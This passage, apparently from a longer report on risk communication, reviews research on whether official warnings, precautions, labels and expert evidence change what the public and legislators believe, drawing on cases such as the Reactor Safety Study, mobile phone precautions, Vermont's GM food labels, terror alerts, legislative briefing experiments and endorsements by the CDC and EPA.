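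The trial could use the official survey, which already asks for full postcodes, but would need to add questions about the register and how likely people think its main scenarios are. With around 3,600 respondents in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over 3 percentage points on a question that splits opinion evenly. If half the households read the leaflet, its effect on those readers would have to be 6 or 7 points to produce a difference that large. Officials could also print a different web address on each version of the leaflet and compare visits to GOV.UK/Prepare, which would not rely on memory. Households in the third group could get the better leaflet a year later.

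## Whether warnings move people the way officials intend: nuclear power, mobile phones and GM food

An official message can have the opposite of its intended effect if people read more into it than officials meant. For example, if a council moves phone masts away from schools as a precaution, parents may feel safer, or they may conclude that the council knows something about masts that they don't. People who think official findings change minds usually assume instead that a warning makes people worry more and a reassurance makes them worry less.

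Disclosure can also calm people because they tend to be less afraid of risks they feel they control. A shopper who can see which foods contain genetically modified (GM) ingredients, for example, can avoid them. If officials keep announcing a danger that never arrives, people may also stop listening, as some smokers seem to have done with the warnings on cigarette packets.

The effect also depends on what other people do with the message. In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and his colleagues set out a theory they called the social amplification of risk. News of a danger reaches the public through scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, any of whom can make it seem bigger or smaller. The public's reaction can then lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which can make the danger seem bigger still. The theory describes past scares well but is much less good at predicting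 them, because it allows for a danger to seem smaller as well as bigger. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat*, points out that Americans came to fear terrorism but not GM food, though many people tried to frighten them about both.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, badly wanted a reassuring report. Its own 1957 study had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock 2021) describes how that study became a favourite of nuclear power's opponents. A 1965 update raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger. The commission did not publish the update until a lawyer threatened to sue in 1973.

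These studies described how bad an accident could be without a usable estimate of how likely it was. In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both. His team mapped the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated how often each part fails, and combined the figures. Suppose a pump fails to start one time in 100, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the risk of losing both pumps is about eleven times as high. The method therefore depends on analysts thinking of everything that could disable several parts at once.

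James Ramey, one of the commissioners, had a section added that compared nuclear accidents with familiar risks such as car and plane crashes, and it became the executive summary. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report in October 1975, with a press release that put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. In January 1979, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* gave viewers a more memorable comparison, saying the study had found a serious accident about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years.

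The study also put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, much higher than the one in a million that regulators had been used to thinking of. At that rate, the 72 American reactors operating in early 1979 would have had a meltdown about once every 236 years, and 1,000 reactors would have had one every 17 years. This is consistent with the comparison with meteors, because Rasmussen's team thought that few meltdowns would do much harm to the public. But someone who remembered only that comparison would have been very surprised by a meltdown.

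Politicians were using the study before it was finished. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. In 1974, when Congress considered extending the act, the cap was $560 million, and the government covered most of it. Rasmussen told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the cap would cover any accident one could reasonably consider credible. According to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1974), twenty senators wanted to wait until independent experts had evaluated the study. To get the bill through, its supporters accepted a clause that delayed the extension until after the committee reviewed the study and Congress had 30 days to reject the bill.

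President Ford vetoed the earlier bill because one clause would have let Congress cancel a law he had already signed. In December 1975, two months after the study's final report, Congress passed a ten-year extension without the clause. *H.R. 8631* (Cannon, 1975) advised Ford to sign it. Morris Udall, a Democratic congressman, later complained that people had used the study to help pass the law. The study probably did more to give supporters of the extension an argument than to change anyone's mind. The Joint Committee had said in 1974 that Congress did not need the technical detail and that expert criticism was unlikely to alter the conclusions enough to matter.

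Experts criticised the study. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) reported that a committee of the American Physical Society had no confidence in the draft's absolute probabilities. At Udall's urging, the NRC commissioned a review chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis's group praised the method but thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its accident probabilities, and could not tell whether they were too high or too low. The group called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

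Lewis went on television to explain that reactors were no less safe than before, but that their safety was less certain than people had thought. The presenter had opened the programme by saying that opponents of nuclear power had got a psychological boost, and another guest, the physicist Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had been "demolished". This is a fairly clear case of amplification, because a correction about uncertainty reached viewers as news about danger.

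On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident restored the study's reputation among engineers. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had worried about, and the accident resulted from both.

The study doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* describes Harris polls in which supporters of nuclear power once outnumbered opponents by three to one. By October 1978 the ratio was two to one. The NRC's retraction and the accident both came later, so neither can explain the fall. Support might have fallen faster without the study, but nobody can tell from these polls.

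Even the effect of the accident is disputed. The Resources article, which reviewed more than 40 polls, concluded that support did not erode afterwards. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* describes work by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who looked at 26 years of polls and found that strong support for building new plants gave way to a fairly even split after the accident, and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. A review written soon after the accident would have missed most of that growth. Rosa also warns that poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In one poll reported in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, but only 23% wanted to close every plant.

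### Precautions against mobile phones

In 2000 an expert group advising the British government concluded that the balance of evidence showed no harm to health from mobile phones, but still recommended a precautionary approach. Officials often hope such advice will calm people who are already worried. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested whether it does.

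Researchers gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria a short text on "electrosmog", a common name for the electromagnetic fields from phones and masts. Everyone read that the risks were debated and that an international commission considered current limits adequate. A randomly chosen group read nothing more about protection. Each of the others also read about one precaution: that the commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, that many communities wanted no masts near schools and hospitals, or that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time. Participants then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7.

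People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not. Differences this large among the four groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The choice of text accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, so it mattered much less than what they already thought. Wiedemann and Schütz found that the three precautions had roughly the same effect. If the effects were equal, each precaution raised the average rating by about half a standard deviation. The increase for the advice to keep exposure low fell just short of statistical significance.

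Half the texts also had a sentence saying that some scientists doubted whether current protection was enough, but it made no detectable difference. This is odd, because scientific doubt is the usual reason for taking precautions. Perhaps people learn more from what authorities do than from what scientists say. Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that the sentence may have been too weak to notice.

In a second experiment, 84 people read the same basic text, and half also read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. The half who read this addition had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health. They also felt slightly more threatened, but not by enough to rule out chance. With so few people, the experiment had only about a two in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

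The finding has held up fairly well in the same group's later work. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, surveyed 639 people at two Swiss universities. Precautions again raised concern without raising trust. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*, studied 3,902 students in nine countries, from Brazil to Japan, and again reported unintended effects on how risky people thought phones were. But nearly all the participants in these studies were at universities, and students may have different worries from, say, parents who live next to a mast.

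Later experiments suggest that precautionary advice raises perceived risk among people who are not anxious by temperament, but not noticeably among anxious people, who may have been worried already. A single question about how threatened people feel also mixes two judgements. Someone who learns how to reduce their exposure could reasonably decide that phones are riskier than they had thought without the precautions, but quite safe with them.

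In May 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The agency's categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes at normal levels of exposure, so the classification was compatible with a tiny risk or none. Someone could easily read it as an official hint that phones are dangerous, and the Innsbruck results make that more plausible. But the participants there read about precautions, not about a cancer category, so the experiments can't show how much the classification changed public opinion.

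### Labels on GM food in Vermont

Opponents of compulsory GM labels used to argue that shoppers would see a label and assume the food was dangerous, an argument also made against phone precautions. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk shared this worry. He got a chance to check it in July 2016, when Vermont became the only American state to require the labels.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared more than 7,800 survey responses from Vermont and the whole country, collected before and after Vermont's labeling law took effect. They subtracted the national change in opposition from Vermont's change to cancel out events that affected everyone equally. By this measure, the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19%. Kolodinsky and Lusk think labels may give people a sense of control. Lusk also told Wallheimer,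 a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers may have seen the label on brands they trusted and decided that GM ingredients must be all right.

That result is striking in a state with a long history of opposition to GM food, but the comparison has serious weaknesses. The two surveys asked different questions. According to Purdue University's *Ag economists*, Vermonters rated how strongly they supported or opposed GM food, while the national sample rated how concerned they were about it. Both surveys used a five-point scale, but a person can be quite concerned about something without opposing it. If the same news affects concern and opposition differently, subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the effect of that news.

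The law was also in force for only 27 days before a federal law replaced it, according to IFT's *Labeling may decrease opposition to genetically engineered food*, although some large companies kept their labels. Vermont is also a single case, so thousands of responses can measure its change in opinion precisely but can't show that labels caused it rather than something else that happened there that summer. For example, campaigners had just won a long fight for labelling, so they had less reason to keep telling people that companies were hiding something. Opposition might have fallen for that reason even if nobody had read a label.

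The study is decent evidence that the labels did not cause a scare, since a large one would probably have shown up despite these problems. It is much weaker evidence that labels reassure people. It also provides little evidence about official warnings, because a GM label lists what is in the food without any warning that it could hurt shoppers.

### Terror alerts and the president

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government repeatedly warned the public that terrorists might strike again. The sociologist Robb Willer suspected that the warnings also helped President George W. Bush. He compared the alerts reported in The Washington Post from February 2001 to May 2004 with Gallup's ratings of the president, and found that Bush's approval tended to rise after an alert, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). If Willer was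 right, the warnings changed what people thought of the government. He did not measure fear of terrorism, so his study can't show whether they also changed what people thought of the danger.

Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, did measure it, and found nearly the opposite. Several of the alerts came out during their long telephone surveys in Michigan and nationally, so they could compare people interviewed before an alert with people interviewed in the six days after it. Concern about another attack rose after five of the six alerts they could study. The average rise was 5 percentage points, excluding the alert that came with Bush's ultimatum to Iraq in March 2003, and it disappeared within a week. Bush's approval rose distinctly only after the ultimatum, when he was about to start a war.

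That exception may explain some of the disagreement, because governments often issue alerts during other events that could affect approval. Davis and Silver's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, but they sometimes had few interviews in the crucial days and could have missed a small rise in approval.

Their results also give little support to the idea that people had tired of the warnings. Two of the later alerts, which came without an obvious event to explain them, had the largest effects on concern. People took some alerts seriously enough to act on them. In February 2003 Americans rushed to buy duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal their windows against a chemical attack, the kind of knock-on effect Kasperson and his colleagues had in mind.

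Experiments on terrorism and leadership are inconclusive. The political scientists Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister found that people who had read about terrorist threats saw Republican incumbents as stronger leaders, according to Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009). But Willer and Adams (2008), in *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*, no longer found an effect on approval of Bush. They showed about half of 1,282 Americans a news story in which officials warned of a possible attack on the scale of 11 September. These people gave homeland security a slightly higher priority, but they approved of Bush no more than the others did.

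Among political moderates, 17% of those who read the warning planned to vote for John McCain, the Republican candidate, compared with 28% of those who didn't. Willer and Adams had thought the warning was more likely to help him. They then proposed that a threat helps leaders whose security policies are popular and hurts those whose policies are not. This fits Bush's popularity after 2001 and the defeat of Spain's governing party after the Madrid bombings in 2004. But they came up with the rule after seeing the results, and the warning had no significant effect on McCain's support in the sample as a whole, so the rule needs testing in a new study.

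### When to expect alarm

People seem most likely to be alarmed by a message when they learn from it that someone in authority is taking a danger more seriously than they had realised. They learned this from the phone texts and the unexpected terror alerts, but not from the Vermont labels, because people there had heard about GM food for years and the labels added no claim of danger. The same effect can therefore help warnings meant to frighten people, such as the pictures on cigarette packets, and undermine precautions meant to calm them.

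Control may matter too, but the evidence for it is weaker. None of the precautions in the first Innsbruck experiment gave readers anything to do themselves. The second experiment offered residents a say, and the increase in how threatened people felt was too small to distinguish from chance. We would expect roughly that result if control calms people, but we wouldn't expect trust to fall, as it did. Smokers also have some control over their risk because they can quit, yet the pictures on cigarette packets still frightened them.

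It is hardest to say what makes a reassurance work, because the main example here failed. Lewis's group objected to the Reactor Safety Study's precision much more than to its view that the risk was low. If the summary had given a wide range for the risk, the NRC would have had less to take back in 1979, though it might also have reassured fewer people in 1975.

Only the claim about precautions has support from several randomised experiments, and those measured modest effects on people at universities shortly after they had read a text. A better experiment would use one unfamiliar technology and four groups. One group would read only a neutral description, while the others would also read that regulators had imposed precautionary limits, that a label lets people avoid the product, or both. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference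 of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups. Researchers could ask participants how risky the technology is with the limits or the label and how risky it would be without them, then repeat the questions a month later, because the concern that terror alerts caused had gone in a week.

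## Whether legislators change position when given official evidence

Public opinion may matter less if legislators read the evidence themselves. But they choose what to read, often after they have picked a side, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence changed their position. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, avoided this problem by working as an unpaid intern in an American state legislature and randomly choosing which bills to brief each member on.

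### Briefings chosen by lottery

He worked for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators from both parties in an unnamed southern state. His experiment covered 76 of the 99 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. For each member he picked four of the bills at random, discussed them in person for about 15 minutes and left a one-page report on each, setting out the problem, the current law and the cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' entitlement to a state scholarship. Every member agreed to a meeting.

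In the experiment, legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they received a briefing and 8.1% of the others. The experiment is known for this relative increase of more than 60%. The absolute increase is about 5 percentage points, or one extra cosponsorship for every 20 or so times a legislator was briefed on a bill.

The briefings mainly affected members who were already likely to agree. Zelizer gauged this likelihood by how often each member had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among members who had done so at an average rate, 10.7% cosponsored a bill after a briefing, compared with 5.1% without one. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, the briefing made little difference. Better information can therefore widen the gap in support between members already inclined to back a bill and everyone else.

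One briefing was critical of its bill because the bill contained a serious drafting error. Of the 21 members briefed on this bill, 13 cosponsored it and 16 voted for it, compared with 43 and 51 of the 55 who were not briefed. This is the best experimental evidence here that information can change a recorded vote, but it is weak. If the briefed members had voted like the others, 19 or 20 of them would have supported the bill, so the difference is only three or four votes. Zelizer also singled out this bill after seeing the results. By the time of the vote, the sponsor had already corrected the error described in the briefing.

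### Colleagues, staff and lobbyists

Most members of this legislature shared office suites, and Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later partly to see whether the effect of a briefing would spread from one member to the next. Over the two years, a briefing raised a member's own chance of cosponsoring a bill by 4.5 percentage points. If only the office neighbour had the briefing, the chance rose by 3.5 points. If both had it, the chance rose by 11.8 points, more than the sum of the two separate effects. The result can't be explained by office neighbours often being friends with similar views, because the briefings on each bill were assigned at random.

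The neighbour's effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached a vote of the whole house and close to zero for bills that died in committee. In the published version of *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer takes this as support for what legislators have told interviewers since the 1970s, that they ask a colleague they trust when they will soon have to vote.

Members of Congress also seem to follow colleagues who sit on the relevant committee. The political scientist Christian Fong studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term. He told the Niskanen Center that colleagues who had often cosponsored such a member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. That is a small share of hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. An assessment could therefore influence many votes even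 if only a few specialists read it.

Who delivers the information may also matter. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report that in the second year the caucus's staffer briefed some members, while a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave others the same kind of briefing. Members cosponsored 26.7% of bills after hearing from the staffer, 13.5% after hearing from the campaigner and 16.3% after hearing from neither.

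The staffer's apparent success was partly luck, because two popular bills came up more often in his briefings. After adjusting for that, Camp and colleagues put his effect at 4 points, plus or minus about 6. The campaigner's effect was about −1 point, plus or minus about 4. Given the first year's result, the staffer's briefings probably did work. But the difference between the two men's effects could easily be due to chance, so the experiment only suggests that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates.

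The same paper reports three more experiments in a northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. Lobbyists for colleges emailed randomly chosen legislators research on student aid and building grants, but it had no detectable effect on whether the legislators tweeted in support. Hardly anyone tweeted in any group, and in the last experiment nobody did. Legislators can also ignore an email much more easily than a visit to their office.

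### Talking without legislating

*Talking Shops* (Zelizer, 2022) studied legislators persuading one another. New members from both parties offered bills for discussion at meetings of their caucus, and the bills to be discussed were chosen at random. Members who came to the meetings were about 5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill if the caucus had discussed it, and the effect was at least as large when the sponsor belonged to the other party. *Talking* (Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs, 2023) reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results.

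Discussed bills were no more likely to pass or be amended, but the experiments included too few bills to rule out an effect on either. This is therefore weak evidence that discussion doesn't change the law. Some of the new cosponsors may also have been polite rather than convinced, since cosponsoring a bill commits a legislator to little. The legislators' own accounts suggested that reputation and reciprocity mattered, with members backing a colleague's bill partly because they would want the same in return.

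Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills took place in conditions where new information was likely to have an effect. The southern legislature had part-time members with little staff. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and it had no committee on veterans' affairs, so members had few other places to learn about the bills. Hardly anyone wants to be seen opposing veterans. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer warned against assuming that his results on office neighbours apply to contested issues, where legislators already know more. A long official report on nuclear power or AI, sent by email and disputed by well-funded groups, would probably influence legislators less than a one-page briefing from a friendly intern.

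### Asking policymakers directly

Surveys can cover more contested subjects and many more places. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, showed local and state policymakers across the United States expert findings on three policy debates. The findings suited Republicans in some debates and Democrats in others, and policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis and got almost the same results. This shows that the calculations were sound, but it did not test whether a new group of policymakers would respond in the same way.

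A newer experiment, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, tested whether policymakers can tell good evidence from bad. In it, 232 mayors, councillors and other local officials read either strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, which is a large and encouraging effect. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, barely changed support. But the officials came from a contact list of more than 15,000 names, and people who agree to take a survey about evidence may be unusually open to it.

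Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked Danish local politicians to interpret simple figures on the performance of public and private services. The politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views, even when they were given more evidence. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, found that American officials know more than the public, but that Republican and Democratic officials disagree about the facts as much as their voters do. We would expect them to disagree less than their voters if officials generally followed the facts.

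Even the encouraging studies measured only what officials said soon after reading the evidence. A better test is whether officials act on it. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. The session made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But mayors can send these letters without winning a vote, and no party campaigns against them.

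### What Congress cites

Researchers can't randomly assign briefings on every subject, so many count citations instead. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang collected congressional committee reports and hearings, along with publications from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning, and matched 424,199 references in them to scientific papers. The share of documents that cited any science grew from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020.

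Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Differences in which committees each party cares about don't fully explain this gap, because when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it produced on average 196 more citations in the next two-year term.

The two parties also cite different papers. In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that only 6.7% of the papers were cited by both parties. They estimated that the share would have been 14.1% if party had made no difference, by randomly shuffling the party labels while keeping the number of citations the same. The shared papers were mostly about subjects such as public finance and the cost of health care, with few on the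 environment or inequality.

Different priorities explain some of this, but probably not most of it. Furnas and colleagues compared documents with almost identical titles and still found little overlap in their citations. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains from a higher minimum, while a right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents.

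Citations can't show that Democrats are more open to persuasion by science. One senator may already want to ban a chemical and ask an aide to find a study that supports the ban, while another reads the same study and changes her mind. If both cite it, the database entries look the same. The jump in citations when a committee changes hands fits the first case much better, because control of the committee changed, not members' beliefs. Many of the documents are also hearing transcripts and witness statements, so the person citing the paper was often a witness, and the majority party chooses most witnesses.

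### The Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years, the Office of Technology Assessment had the job of giving both parties in Congress the same account of a technology. Congress created the office in 1972, mainly because legislators depended on the president's agencies for technical advice and had come to distrust them over projects such as a supersonic airliner. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees asked for studies, the staff assembled panels of outside experts and interested groups, and the office published about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to genetic engineering.

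The Office of Technology Assessment's reports to Congress set out policy options and their likely consequences, but did not recommend one. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the office stayed neutral to survive. A presidential adviser does well by being loyal to one boss, but the office answered to dozens of legislators from both parties, any of whom could turn against it if it took sides. In its early years, critics had accused it of working for Senator Edward Kennedy.

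Members of Congress used reports from the Office of Technology Assessment, but it's hard to name anyone who changed sides because of one. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen employees. Opponents of the practice relied on the report until 1988, when Congress banned most private employers from using the tests. In 1984 a paper for the office concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office refused. Congress went on funding missile defence, though usually with less than President Reagan wanted. In both cases, members who already had doubts gained a respectable source for them.

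Republicans won control of both houses in the 1994 election after promising to cut the cost of government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment was the smallest of Congress's support agencies and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of Congress's own budget. Critics said its studies often took too long to be useful and that other bodies could do the work. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the final budget left it out and the office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it.

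Bimber argues that the office closed because few members would fight for it when the new majority needed something to cut. Many members found it useful, but because it was neutral, hardly any of them found it essential. This suggests that an assessor can be neutral enough for both parties to trust and still be closed. Bimber's explanation seems more convincing to me than that of some supporters, who blame hostility to science, although Republicans who remembered the missile defence paper may have felt some hostility.

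Nobody has measured what Congress lost. Zelizer offers a small comparison from the southern state he studied, which had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs to save money. The typical House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills in the committee's last two years and 4.7% in the two years after, with no similar fall for other bills. Other things could have changed at the same time, but we would expect this drop if members had relied on the committee to tell them what the bills did. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, restored some of what Congress had given up by setting up a larger team to assess technologies.

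### A warning label for social media

The Surgeon General's advisory on social media is a more recent test, and it is unusual because some legislators wrote its warning into law. In May 2023, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy warned in the advisory that there was not enough evidence to conclude that social media was safe for children. He cited a study in which adolescents who used it for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of symptoms such as depression and anxiety. He also described benefits and asked for more research. In December 2023, the National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. The two conclusions are compatible, since research can fail to prove either that a product is safe or that it is harmful.

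In June 2024 Murthy went further and asked Congress, in a New York Times article, to require a warning label like the one on cigarettes. He had no power to impose one himself. Forty-two state and territorial attorneys general backed him that September. Senators Katie Britt, a Republican, and John Fetterman, a Democrat, introduced a bill, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended.

States moved faster. In 2025, Minnesota passed the first law to require labels, and California and New York followed before the end of the year. California's law most clearly follows Murthy, because its label begins "The Surgeon General has warned". Platforms must show the label to young users for ten seconds when they first open the app each day, and for at least 30 seconds after three hours of use. The study that the advisory cited also used a three-hour threshold, so the match is probably deliberate.

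The votes are poor evidence of what persuaded legislators. Minnesota's legislature passed its label as part of a large budget bill on health and children's services, so members could not vote on the label alone. The U.S. Senate passed a different bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not take it up. With a majority that large, most senators would presumably have voted the same way without the advisory.

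The order of events also suggests that legislators would have acted anyway. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's own research on teenage girls and Instagram. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November. Seattle's public schools sued several platforms in January 2023, and Utah passed laws restricting children's accounts in March. All of this came before the advisory. More than 40 states sued Facebook's owner, Meta, five months after the advisory, but they had been investigating for almost two years. Parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths had also become some of the country's most effective campaigners. At a Senate hearing in January 2024 they held up photographs of their children, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised to them.

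The evidence that Murthy influenced legislators is stronger for their choice of labels. Three states passed label laws within 18 months of his article, and one of those laws mentions his office by name. But Colorado's legislature had already voted, a month before the article, to make platforms show young users regular notices about social media's effects on their health. My best guess is that parents, leaks and lawsuits created the demand for a law, and that Murthy's proposal led some states to choose labels over other measures.

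The courts may block some of the warnings that legislatures require. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, a government can fairly easily require a business to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, but it has to meet a much stricter test if the message is disputed. In March 2024 a federal appeals court found that graphic warnings on cigarettes were factual enough. In a separate case that month, it refused to let Texas require health warnings on pornography sites. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's notices before they took effect, ruling that they probably violated the platforms' freedom of speech.

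California's wording may help its social media label survive a legal challenge, because the Surgeon General did give the warning, whatever one thinks of the evidence. But the state tried something similar with the weedkiller glyphosate. One version of that warning accurately said that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, and added that American regulators disagreed. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected it because the underlying science was still in dispute. Platforms that challenge the social media label can make the same argument and cite the National Academies' official assessment.

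## Whether it matters that a government is the source

People might take a risk assessment more seriously when it comes from a government. Officials may have better experts than anyone else, and because they don't sell the product, they have less reason than a company to play down its dangers. People may also pay more attention to a warning from someone with the power to ban the technology. Other sources may have only some of these advantages. University scientists have expertise but can't ban anything, and a company's engineers may know more about its product than any regulator but also want to sell it. A government's name can also put off people who dislike whoever is in power.

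### The same facts from different sources

The simplest test is to add an agency's name to a message and change nothing else. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, did this with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2021 they asked about 31,000 Americans who should still wear masks in indoor public places. For a random half, the answer that only unvaccinated people needed to began with "Following CDC recommendations". Of the people who saw those words, 30% chose that answer, compared with 24% of the rest. The effect was about the same for strong Democrats and strong Republicans, with an estimated difference of less than 1 percentage point, give or take 3 or 4.

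By September the CDC had changed its advice to say that everyone should wear masks indoors. Adding the same label to that answer then raised the share of people who chose it by only 1.5 points. The reversal may have reduced the agency's credibility, but 68% already chose that answer without the label, which left fewer people to persuade. In both experiments, some people may also have picked the labelled answer because it looked like the correct one.

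Politicians did much worse. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Baxter-King and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to get one. Telling people that Donald Trump endorsed the vaccine reduced the share who said they were likely to get it by 9 percentage points. His endorsement put Democrats off and slightly encouraged strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. Both men worked for the government, so the contrast must come from Fauci's expertise or Trump's politics, not their official status.

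In spring 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with people who were still unvaccinated. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered the share who were likely to get the vaccine by about 10 points, and Fauci's no longer helped. But many of the people most willing to listen had already gotten the vaccine, so the results don't show that Fauci had lost his influence over the country as a whole.

A president can also affect trust in an agency's science without endorsing anything. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, studied a policy that let farmers spray citrus trees with antibiotics to fight a disease. It was a rare case in which the EPA had defended the same policy with the same evidence under Trump and under Biden. The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats online, and most of them read some objections to spraying followed by the EPA's arguments that it was safe. The text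 attributed these arguments to the EPA under Biden for some readers and under Trump for others. Among those who read Biden's name, 28.6% wanted spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read Trump's, who also trusted the EPA's evaluation less. The gap was about the same when the text said "the relevant regulatory agency" instead of naming the EPA, so Democrats weren't just reacting to a particular view of the EPA.

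The objections affected participants' views more than who was president did. Burnitt and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that 46.9% of participants who read neither the objections nor the EPA's reply wanted spraying to stay legal. Even under a president participants liked, the EPA's evidence did not offset the doubts its opponents had raised.

Some of the distrust carried over into behavior. Participants could split a $1 bonus with a group that opposes the spraying, and they gave it an average of 39 cents after reading about Trump's EPA and 34 cents after reading about Biden's. But in a separate survey a few days later, both sets of participants were willing to pay about the same for orange juice. The researchers could not recruit enough Republicans to test whether Biden's name would have put them off as much.

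These results are fairly consistent if people can separate an agency from the president when nobody reminds them of the connection, as they seem able to do. Biden was already president when the CDC label persuaded both parties equally, but the question did not mention him. Outside surveys, people often hear the two mentioned together. Burnitt and colleagues searched American television news from 2009 to 2024 and found that in 37% of the broadcasts that mentioned an agency's regulation, the same 15 seconds also included a reference to the president's administration. For the EPA the figure was 53%.

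### Agencies, leaders and companies

Metcalf and Nash (2022) compared more sources in *Communicating Risk across the Political Divide*. In May 2021, they gave about 1,650 Americans and 1,650 Canadians accurate facts about climate change, COVID-19 vaccines, plastic pollution and pesticides in food. They randomly varied whether the facts came from a national or international agency; a national, regional or local leader; or a group of large companies or insurers.

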